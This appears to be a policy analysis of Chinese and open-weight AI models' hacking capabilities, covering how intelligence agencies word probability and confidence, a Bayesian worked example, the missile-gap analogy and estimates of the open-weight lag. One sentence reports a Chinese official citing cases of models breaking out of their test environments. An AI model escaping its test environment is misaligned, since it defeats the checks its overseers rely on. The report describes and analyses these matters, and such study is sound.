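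Zhipu wrote in its announcement of GLM-5.3 that an open world "must also have an open shield". The phrase describes a defensive use for the model but gives no information about military customers.

Direct evidence of how a state trains for attacks would be more useful than a contract. Recorded Future News reported earlier in 2026 on leaked documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, writes that China could use the platform to train AI to support such attacks. If so, a state unit could improve a downloaded model by letting it practise there, without the developer's help. The documents are evidence that this opportunity exists, but not that anyone has used it to train a successful model.

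### China's view of American models

Chinese officials have to assess American models that they mostly cannot download. On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. His ministry is responsible for foreign intelligence and the secret police. Stan (2026) reports in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much easier to find vulnerabilities and develop malware, which he said put Chinese infrastructure at serious risk. Chen gave no example of an attack and did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

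Chen could have reached this view from public evidence alone. UK AISI had published its results for Mythos Preview in the spring, and Anthropic's own exploit tests had been public since May. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing*, a detailed account available in Chinese, describes how the American internet company tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Other models had found many of the same flaws but often stopped there, whereas Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a working exploit and test it. This closely matches Chen's claim that some countries and organisations can now find flaws in large numbers and connect them into attacks automatically.

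The public evidence on GPT-5.5-Cyber was thinner. OpenAI had presented it in May, but the UK AISI and CAISI tests described above used GPT-5.5. CAISI tested that model with the outer filters off, so its results were probably a reasonable guide to what a specialised version could do. Chen named models from the spring even though UK AISI had published results for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 in July. He may have chosen the older models because they were famous, or written the passage before those results came out.

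Public evidence also showed that an American model had been used in attacks on Chinese targets. A few days before the article appeared, Anthropic had published its account of GTG-10007, the Claude users who mostly attacked victims inside China. Chen could have cited this case, but the attackers spoke Chinese and had not used Mythos, which would have made it an awkward example.

Chen risked little by publishing his article, which also served other purposes. He listed threats to political security first, criticised foreign export controls and closed models, and did not mention China's own hacking operations. The export ban proposed a month later is better evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, because it could reduce Chinese companies' sales abroad. Chen was largely right about the capabilities, but his warning about the risk to infrastructure is harder to assess. Martin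 notes that reports of vulnerabilities had reached record levels by September but that nobody had yet observed a matching increase in attacks.

Other Chinese officials distrust foreign tests of Chinese models. On 1 September Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration complained that some countries publish misleading reports to discredit other countries' AI, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. At the same press conference, Wang warned that advanced models' ability to find vulnerabilities had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence, and cited recent cases of models breaking out of their test environments. Much of the public evidence for that warning came from American companies and British government testers.

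## How intelligence analysts combine the evidence

An official who asks about a Chinese model usually wants a single judgement. To produce it, analysts have to decide how far to trust each test score, attack report, chip count and press release, combine them, and word the conclusion. American and British intelligence agencies follow published rules for this. The rules don't make weak evidence stronger, but they help readers see how sure the analysts are and why.

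### What "likely" means

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for American analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Congress demanded better standards in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), ties each term for likelihood to a range of percentages. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets a similar "probability yardstick" for British analysts. The British ranges below come from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

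| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
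| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The two scales are similar but not interchangeable. An American analyst who puts a chance at 42 per cent has to call it "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who puts a chance at 38 per cent must decide which of those two terms is closer.

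PHIA prefers words to figures because a number like 55 per cent looks more precise than most intelligence allows. But the words convey the intended probability only to readers who know the scale.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber when it came out, but it does not appear to have published a percentage range for "probably". Directive 203, which sets such ranges, doesn't apply to CAISI, because CAISI belongs to a standards agency and not to the intelligence community. A reader who assumes the directive's range will take "probably" to mean 55 to 80 per cent, when CAISI may have been almost sure.

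### Probability and confidence

Probability is how likely a claim is to be true, and confidence is how good the grounds are for that estimate. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complicated and changeable the subject is. A low rating also means the estimate could change a lot when new evidence arrives.

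An analyst might put the chance that Alibaba has an unreleased model better at hacking than GLM-5.3 at 50 per cent, but one leaked test result could move that estimate to 10 or 90 per cent. An official should therefore rely on it much less than on the 50 per cent chance that a fair coin lands heads, which nobody needs to doubt.

Closely related claims about one company can also warrant very different levels of confidence. Z.ai, a Japanese government institute and Anthropic have all measured GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits for known browser flaws, so analysts can be highly confident that it has this ability. Z.ai probably now has a better model in-house, since developers normally work on the next model while they sell the current one. But that is an assumption about how companies behave, and no outsider has tested such a model.

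ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse "high confidence" with "highly likely". It lists what analysts can base confidence on but does not define the levels, so two agencies may attach the same label to different amounts of evidence. Companies also use these labels. Anthropic attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", although no public standard defines what a company means by that.

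### What the NCSC has said

The British rules are easiest to see at work in NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which came out in May 2025. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, called it a declassified intelligence assessment, Tech Monitor reported. Its judgements included these:

- AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient.
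- If defences did not improve in time, there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.
- Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, were unlikely by 2027.
- In the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use the full potential of AI in advanced operations.

The NCSC did not name any country or AI model. It described its sources only in general terms, disclosed none of the evidence, and gave no confidence ratings for its judgements. Outsiders can therefore see how probable the agency thought each claim was, but not whether it had good grounds for thinking so.

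In its general standards, PHIA (2025) asks analysts to make falsifiable judgements that include a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The prediction about automated attacks meets this standard fairly well, although the meaning of "advanced" is open to some dispute. The first judgement is so broad that it was very unlikely to turn out wrong.

By late 2026, the prediction about automation was still accurate for the best-documented attacks, in which people chose the targets or stepped in at decision points. It seems less likely to hold in 2027, since several models can now finish a simulated network attack alone. The judgement about states has been less accurate. The GTG-10007 group, which included two undergraduates, used an ordinary commercial model to produce working exploits for network equipment. The NCSC had, however, warned that "technical surprise is likely".

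The agency was more specific about countries in its October 2025 annual review. According to The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*, the agency wrote that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models to avoid detection, scout targets, sort stolen data and help develop exploits. The agency did not describe how well the models performed.

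The NCSC disclosed much more in March 2026, though about models in general. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it described a simulated attack on a company network in which the best public models had improved over eighteen months from almost no progress to completing more than half the steps. No model completed the attack, a full attempt cost about £65, and the models' activity was noisy and fairly easy to detect. Outsiders can challenge figures like these, but the figures don't show what any particular state can do.

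The following month, NCSC head Richard Horne described an "eye-watering level of sophistication" in China's military and intelligence agencies, according to The Record. His judgement is about the hackers, who could be that sophisticated without any AI.

His best-known statement, from November, was that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against critical infrastructure. It isn't clear whether "highly likely" applies to both the intent and the positioning, and the statement has no timeframe. "Best positioned" is also a comparison, so China could be better positioned than Russia and Iran without being especially good at using AI. The statement would be hard to score as a forecast, but it comes from a speech, and the formal assessment may be more careful.

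The NCSC published that assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, on the same day. It looks ahead to 2028 and describes the agency's sources in the same general terms as in 2025. The agency's annual review, which drew its wider lessons from 337 incidents, gives at least one concrete finding. None of the AI use that the NCSC had observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade association techUK. This finding supports the agency's view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals.

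The exact words of a judgement matter, and they often change before they reach the public. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC thought a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware was "highly likely" by 2028. For the same judgement, techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* has "likely", and Global Times, citing The Guardian, has "probably". On the yardstick, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent, while "likely" and "probably" both mean 55 to 75 per cent. The Straits Times headline, that Britain "must expect" an attack, gives no probability.

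Something similar had happened in June. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Horne as saying it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology. RUSI, the think tank that hosted the lecture, wrote "likely" in its summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. An analyst who uses a British judgement as evidence should take the wording from the NCSC's own document.

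### American assessments and the House report

The main public American judgement is ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. According to Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), the assessment treats AI as central to national security and China as the most prominent competitor. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) adds that the assessment covers the use of AI in combat and in economic competition.

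As these summaries describe it, the assessment is much more about national power than the skill of any model. It is an unclassified survey of every major threat to the United States, so it gives conclusions without the intelligence behind them. Gabbard testified three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so the assessment can't help anyone judge whether China has reached Mythos-level capability.

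The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argued that the assessment understated cyber risks and China's strategy on Taiwan. Outsiders can't settle a dispute like this because public judgements are released without the underlying reports.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China were much more specific in their joint report of November 2026, which concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The foreword cites Anthropic's and CAISI's findings on GLM-5.3 in support, and these are sound evidence about that model. CAISI's estimate of a lag of around four months also fits the conclusion, but the difference between four and six months is smaller than the spread between testing methods.

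Because the report has a classified annex, outsiders see only part of the case. The annex may contain independent evidence about unreleased models, or it may contain mostly details about military customers, so its existence alone isn't a reason to raise or lower an estimate.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Analysts rarely publish the arithmetic behind a judgement, and many don't do any. Doing the arithmetic is still a useful way to check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. Every number in this example is invented.

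Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the chance that a foreign developer holds an unreleased model that can build complete exploits for at least half of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. She starts at 30 per cent, based on the developer's past work and computing power. The developer then publishes a model that does badly on ExploitBench, and a month later announces a new flagship model but withholds its weights.

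Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The analyst thinks a developer without a strong model would very probably publish a weak one, since it has nothing better to release. A developer with a strong model might also publish a weak one, but less often. She thinks a developer is three times as likely to withhold weights if it has a strong model than if it doesn't.

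| Evidence | Chance if the strong model exists | Chance if it doesn't | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 30% |
| Weak public release | 40% | 80% | 18% |
| Weights withheld | 60% | 20% | 39% |

A probability of 30 per cent equals odds of 0.43. The weak release halves the odds to 0.21, a probability of 18 per cent, and the withheld weights then triple them to 0.64, or 39 per cent.

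Multiplying like this assumes that the two facts are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the developer's government has introduced an export rule that gives every large developer a reason to weaken its public models and withhold the weights of its best ones. Under the rule, the chance of a weak release might be 90 per cent and the chance of withheld weights 80 per cent, whether or not the developer has a strong model. Neither fact then helps analysts tell whether it has one, so the estimate goes back to 30 per cent.

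Applying the rule to only one of the facts would be a mistake. If the analyst uses the rule to explain the withheld weights but still counts the weak release against the developer, her estimate is 18 per cent. If she uses it to explain only the weak release, her estimate is 56 per cent.

She may not know whether the developer was responding to the rule. If she starts with a 50 per cent chance that it was, seeing both facts raises that chance to about 80 per cent, because they had a 72 per cent chance of occurring together if the developer was responding to the rule and about an 18 per cent chance if it was not. Her final estimate is therefore about 32 per cent, much nearer to 30 than to 39.

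The answer also depends on guesses that reasonable people would dispute. If 40 per cent of developers without a strong model would withhold weights anyway, in order to sell access, the final estimate without the export rule is 24 per cent instead of 39. Analysts can see from the calculation that they disagree about how often companies withhold weights to sell access. They can study that question, though the calculation alone doesn't settle it.

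Under the directive, 24, 30, 32 and 39 per cent all count as "unlikely". An official who saw only that word would miss most of the discussion, but for many decisions that wouldn't matter. A hospital network that needs months to patch its systems should probably prepare for a danger with a 30 per cent chance.

### The missile gap

Declassified records show how this kind of reasoning has worked in past cases. The closest parallel is the "missile gap", the belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States.

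The belief began with real achievements. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In a Special National Intelligence Estimate that December, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about ten missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or three years after the first ten.

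The analysts had good evidence of missile test flights but had not seen missiles being mass-produced or deployed in large numbers. They based the larger estimates on what Soviet industry could produce and on the judgement that Moscow would want a large force as soon as possible. Soviet leaders encouraged these estimates. In November 1959 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

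The estimates fell as the date approached:

| Date of estimate | Expected Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Actual force, autumn 1961 | about 4 launchers |

Photographs did most to correct the error. American U-2 spy planes had flown over parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force. But President Eisenhower limited the flights, and they missed much of the country, so analysts who believed in the gap could reasonably reply that the missiles were somewhere else. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 satellites had photographed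 most of the areas where analysts expected to find missiles. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had begun spying for Britain and the United States, also reported that the force was small.

Failing to find missiles was weak evidence that there were none until coverage was good. Similarly, a lack of reported attacks with a particular AI model is weak evidence that none have occurred, unless such attacks would probably have been detected and reported.

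The analysts were wrong about what Soviet leaders would choose to build, though not obviously wrong about Soviet industry, which could have built more missiles than it did. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, took hours to prepare and needed an enormous launch site, so the leaders built only a few and waited for a better design. They also gave priority to shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe.

Estimates of foreign AI use evidence similar to that used in Cold War estimates of Soviet missiles. A company's announcement is like Khrushchev's boast about missiles, and a count of chips is like a count of factories. Downloading a model and testing it is like satellite photography, and it has corrected some estimates that were too high and others that were too low. Governments have no equally direct public evidence about models that companies keep in-house.

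Analysts should not discount every alarming estimate, because estimates can also be too low. A forecast based on Z.ai's chips and base model would have been too low for GLM-5.3. American estimates of the Soviet missile force were also too low for several years in the mid-1960s, after analysts had learned to distrust large numbers.

Unlike many current statements about AI, the estimates gave quantities and dates, so the analysts could find out that they had been wrong.

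### How analysts guard against error

The mistake about Soviet choices is an example of mirror-imaging, the assumption that another country's leaders think like one's own. American planners would have built a large force quickly, so they expected the Soviet Union to do the same. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was dangerous, and a Western analyst makes the same kind of mistake by assuming from this that a Chinese company withholds a model for the same reason.

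ODNI requires analysts to consider alternative explanations and, where appropriate, to identify indicators that would make one of them more likely. They could list what they would expect to see under each explanation for why Alibaba's flagship model is closed. A company worried about danger would probably vet customers who want help with hacking tasks, while one that wanted revenue would sell to almost anyone. If regulation were the reason, other Chinese companies with very large models should close them too, and smaller models should stay open. Writing these predictions down beforehand makes it harder for analysts to fit every new fact to the explanation they already prefer.

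Analysts also have to state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. The missile estimate depended almost entirely on how much the Soviet leadership wanted a large force. In estimates of AI lag, analysts often assume that a company's best public model is close to its best model. Since Tencent and Moonshot began weakening their releases, any assessment needs to state that assumption in its own sentence. PHIA also asks analysts to consider whether someone may be hiding information or trying to deceive them, although a company can weaken a public model without intending either.

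Pressure from people with a stake in the answer is harder to deal with. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funding, gave much lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviets were ahead in missiles. None of them had to lie, because the evidence was too thin to rule out any of their claims.

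AI estimates face pressure from both directions. Officials who want to defend export controls may welcome a large American lead, and officials who want new restrictions may welcome a small one. The NCSC also has a reason to describe threats vividly, because it campaigns for better security. Horne used the November warning to urge organisations to stop "doing tech on the cheap". That doesn't make the agency's judgements wrong, and most of the security work it recommends would be worth doing anyway.

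Both countries' rules forbid analysts from shaping a judgement to suit a policy. The United States also has an ombuds, a senior official who takes analysts' complaints about political interference. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first, but can go directly to the ombuds if they think those procedures wouldn't keep their names confidential. The ombuds operates independently but reports to a senior official inside ODNI, so the protection depends partly on the people in charge. CAISI, company researchers and congressional committees are outside this system.

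Another danger is counting one source several times. Before the Iraq war, American analysts relied heavily on a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence had questioned him and passed on his claims, which appeared in many American reports and looked better supported than they were. He later admitted he had made the story up.

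Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 was substantive, but its results have been repeated in a similar way. Anthropic published them in September, journalists reported them, and the House committees used them in November. The press then covered the committees' report. An official who reads all of these has seen one measurement, plus whatever independent evidence each publication added.

In the invented example, the estimate was 18 per cent after the weak release, and the withheld weights raised it to 39. If the analyst read about the withheld weights in a newspaper, a think-tank paper and a committee report, and counted each as new evidence, she would reach 85 per cent instead. In the directive's terms, the claim would have moved from unlikely to very likely because of repeated reports that added no new information.

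The remedy is to trace every claim to whoever first observed it. PHIA requires British analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment, with the main evidence for and against each judgement, so that someone can audit it later. The public versions omit these references. The NCSC couldn't publish all of them without exposing intelligence sources, but it could give a confidence rating for each judgement and state which judgements rest mainly on public evidence. Outsiders could then check that evidence themselves.

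## How fast foreign developers are catching up

Officials estimated that the best open-weight models released in 2025 trailed the most capable models in hacking by 6 to 10 months. Their estimate for GLM-5.3 in August 2026 was about four months. These estimates come from different tests, so they don't establish a steady approach to parity. A model can also be only a few months behind while the difference in ability is large and growing.

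### The published estimates

UK AISI tested open-weight models privately in 2025. In July 2026, it disclosed that models released between January and September 2025 had trailed the best closed models by six to ten months, and it put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. A few weeks earlier, AISI official Andrew Strait had said publicly that open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). CAISI put GLM-5.3 four months behind, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The latest estimate comes from outside government. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's short analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

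| Estimate | Models | Lag (months) | Method and frontier used |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, tests in 2025 | Open-weight models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 | Internal tests against the best closed models |
| UK AISI official, 4 June 2026 | Open models in general | 5–7 | No method given; "leading frontier systems" |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 | Matching with older closed models on short tasks and cyber ranges |
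| CAISI, 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | about 4 | Leading American systems; Reuters gave no method |
| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Index of cyber benchmarks; best closed models |

Only UK AISI's two sets of tests come close to forming a series. The institute compares them in its discussion of short hacking tasks, where V4 Pro was five months behind and GLM-5.2 was four months behind. On a like-for-like basis, the lag therefore probably fell from 6–10 months to 4–5 months. The seven-month end of the July range comes from simulated network attacks, for which UK AISI has given no separate 2025 figure.

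The midpoint of the estimated lag fell from 8 months for models released around May 2025 to 4.5 months for models released around May 2026. In those 12 months, open-weight developers made progress that had taken closed frontier developers about 15.5 months, a rate roughly 30 per cent faster. If they kept up that rate, the lag would disappear in late summer 2027. This projection is unreliable because it is based on only two points, one of which is a range four months wide. Progress may also slow as developers catch up, because they have less to learn from the models ahead of them.

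The series compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, so it is a guide to foreign progress only while the best open-weight models are foreign. UK AISI did not name the models it tested in 2025, and American companies also published open weights that year.

Strait's figure may not be a separate measurement. When he spoke, GLM-5.2 did not exist, and V4 Pro was five months behind on UK AISI's short tasks and at least seven months behind on its best-known cyber range. The apparent improvement from "five to seven" months in June to "four to seven" in July could be due only to the addition of one new model.

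In CAISI's cyber comparisons, the gap did not narrow over the summer. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a model four months older, and later put GLM-5.3 four months behind as well.

Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags differ by less than three months, but the large jump of spring 2026 falls between them. CAISI's estimate of four months, counted back from the model's announcement in mid-August, gives mid-April, just after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months gives late January or early February, around the time of Opus 4.6, assuming that Epoch counted from the model's release.

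Every lag in the table is also measured on the day the open-weight model came out, when the lag is shortest. On 15 June 2026, the best open-weight model UK AISI had tested was V4 Pro, which matched a closed model nearly seven months old. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and the lag dropped to four months. Defenders who plan around the lower number will sometimes have more time than they think, but they can't know when the next release will come.

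Some tests now show no lag. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GLM-5.3 was the only model in the A Security test to find every planted flaw at least once in three runs, ahead of closed models including GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test left out Anthropic's models and covered only guided attacks on websites, so it would be a mistake to add its result to UK AISI's series of lag estimates as a lag of zero.

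### Hacking compared with everything else

Estimates of the lag in general capability often appear beside the cyber estimates as if they measured the same thing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, used outside data to put the general lag at four to eight months. Epoch AI gives a general average of four months for 2026. In May, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind, and the model it matched to GLM-5.2 in July implies a lag of about six months.

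| Source | Models | All subjects (months) | Hacking only (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Open models of 2025 | 4–8 | 6–10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 | – |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 6 | about 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | – | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | Open models of 2026 | 4 on average | 6–7 (GLM-5.3) |

CAISI's estimates that V4 Pro was eight months behind in April 2026 and GLM-5.3 four months behind in August are in different columns because they measure different things. Comparing them would suggest that China had halved its lag, but most of that drop would come from the change in what was measured. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, V4 Pro was already only five months behind.

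The sources disagree on whether open-weight models trail further in hacking than in general capability. Figures from UK AISI and Epoch AI suggest that they do, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The choice of tests may explain the difference. Most of the about fifteen benchmarks in Epoch's cyber index measure how well a model builds exploits, and open-weight models were especially weak at that until GLM-5.3. CAISI also includes capture-the-flag puzzles and two older hacking tests. In addition, GLM-5.2's weak programming scores lowered its general rating but not its cyber rating.

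### The speed of the frontier

A four-month lag matters more the faster the frontier moves. UK AISI tracks this speed by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It reports that the length of tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, and called that an upper bound on the doubling time.

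In February 2026 the institute revised the figure to 4.7 months, using only data from after reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "significantly outperformed" even the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The institute could not tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. Both models also solved nearly all of its longest tasks, so the tests were too easy to measure the models' limits.

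The estimates of 8 months and 4.7 months cover different periods, and the 8-month figure was only a bound, so the revision does not prove that progress suddenly became almost twice as fast. Better evidence of acceleration comes from the research firm Lyptus, which tested models on 291 tasks with help from ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

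Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, as much as the longest lag in UK AISI's series. If open-weight models benefit as much from extra tokens, an attacker willing to pay for them could do with today's open model what defenders expected only from a later one. However, Lyptus's figure is for a closed model, and GLM-5.2 stalled well before the end of UK AISI's range.

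### How the lag can shrink while the gap grows

The lag is a length of time, and the gap is a difference in ability. If task length doubles at a steady rate, a simple formula connects them:

frontier's lead in task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Lyptus found that open models lagged the best closed models by 5.7 months. This happened to match its estimate of how long task length had recently taken to double, so the best closed models could handle tasks twice as long as open models could. When the best closed models could handle three-hour tasks, open models could handle tasks of about an hour and a half.

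The same formula can be applied to the middle of UK AISI's ranges, with an invented third case in which the frontier speeds up again:

| Case | Lag (months) | Doubling time (months) | Frontier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, original doubling time | 8 | 8 | 2.0 times |
| Spring 2026, revised doubling time | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.9 times |
| Invented faster frontier | 4.5 | 3 | 2.8 times |

Between the top two rows, the lag nearly halves but the lead hardly changes, because more progress now happens in each month. In the bottom row, the lag stays at four and a half months while the lead grows by almost half. An official who follows only the lag would see China catching up in the first comparison and no change in the second.

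The lead measured in hours grows even when the ratio of task lengths stays constant. If a foreign model can do one-hour tasks and an American model can do two-hour tasks, the lead is one hour. After both task lengths have doubled twice, the lead is four hours.

Whether the lead held steady from 2025 to 2026 depends on the correct doubling time for 2025. If the frontier was already doubling every 4.7 months then, an eight-month lag meant a 3.3-fold lead, and open models have since narrowed it considerably.

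A sudden jump in capability widens the gap without changing the lag of existing models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, so its release immediately widened the gap by that much ordinary progress.

Scores on ExploitBench show the gap between Chinese and American models widening and then narrowing within six weeks. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 was 36 percentage points below Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, the joint test covered a better Chinese model, Kimi K3, but also newer American ones, and the gap was 44 points, according to The Decoder's figures. By mid-August it was 24 points, based on scores that eWeek took from Z.ai for GLM-5.3 and the best American model. The test set-ups differed, but the changes are too large for that to be the only cause.

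### Forecasts checked against events

In June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk. Tang had an interest in promoting his company, but he may also have known how its next model was doing, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months later.

Whether GLM-5.3 fulfils the prediction depends on what "on a par" means. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests it built complete browser exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. By that measure, Tang's prediction came true four months before its deadline. GLM-5.3 was further behind on the broader set of programs in ExploitGym, and Epoch's index seems to place it at a level from before the spring jump. The two models can't be compared directly on long network attacks, because no result for GLM-5.3 on "The Last Ones" appears to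 be public.

It is also unclear which Mythos model Tang meant. If he meant Anthropic's later Mythos 5, the prediction fails, because that model was far ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits in the figures eWeek gives. He also spoke of what China would have, which could include a model that no outsider has seen.

For defenders, it may matter more that GLM-5.3 can do the kind of work that made Mythos Preview alarming. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a report of 29 October in which GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working one-click exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Kumari reports that in an Anthropic experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, was given public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known one, and combined them into an exploit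 with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

In June, Strait expected open models to match Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber within months. His estimated lag of five to seven months, counted from Mythos Preview's announcement in April, means they would catch up between September and November. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, so open models caught up on browser exploits slightly sooner than he predicted. It is too early to say whether he was right about long attacks.

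UK AISI was more careful in July, warning that its lag estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. The warning was sensible, because a follower that kept to the old trend would have needed much longer. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend, so a developer four to seven months behind the trend would have matched it between March and June 2027. Z.ai matched it on browser exploits in August 2026, so at least one open-weight developer quickly repeated that part of the jump. The evidence that any has repeated the jump in long attacks is much weaker. Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 could be as much as eight months behind on those, twice CAISI's overall cyber figure.

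Matching Mythos Preview no longer means matching the frontier. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, did far better than GLM-5.3 in a similar test by Irregular. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as Astra should appear between January and April 2027. This projection assumes that Astra was not another jump ahead of the trend, and that a developer who builds such a model will release its weights.

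### What could change the pace

GLM-5.3 is a reason to expect a shorter lag. Z.ai achieved its gain in only two months without a larger base model, and other developers can try the same training methods. They can also train on exploits written by GLM-5.3, which American companies' filters cannot block. If Moonshot or DeepSeek soon publishes a model with a similar gain, that will suggest the method spreads easily. If no other developer does, Z.ai's result may have depended on skills or data that its rivals lack.

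American companies can also shorten the measured lag by holding finished models back for longer, even if Chinese developers make no progress. The figure would look worse, but the danger to the public would not arrive any sooner.

Limits on chips could lengthen the lag if further gains in hacking require far more computing for post-training. Tighter control over American models' outputs could also lengthen it. Both effects would probably take months to show in released models, so a short lag in early 2027 would not prove that the restrictions had failed.

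The largest uncertainty is how fast American models will improve. If the spring jump was a one-time advance, foreign developers can catch up as they did after earlier advances. If American models have begun to improve faster and foreign developers keep their present pace, both the time lag and the capability gap will grow.

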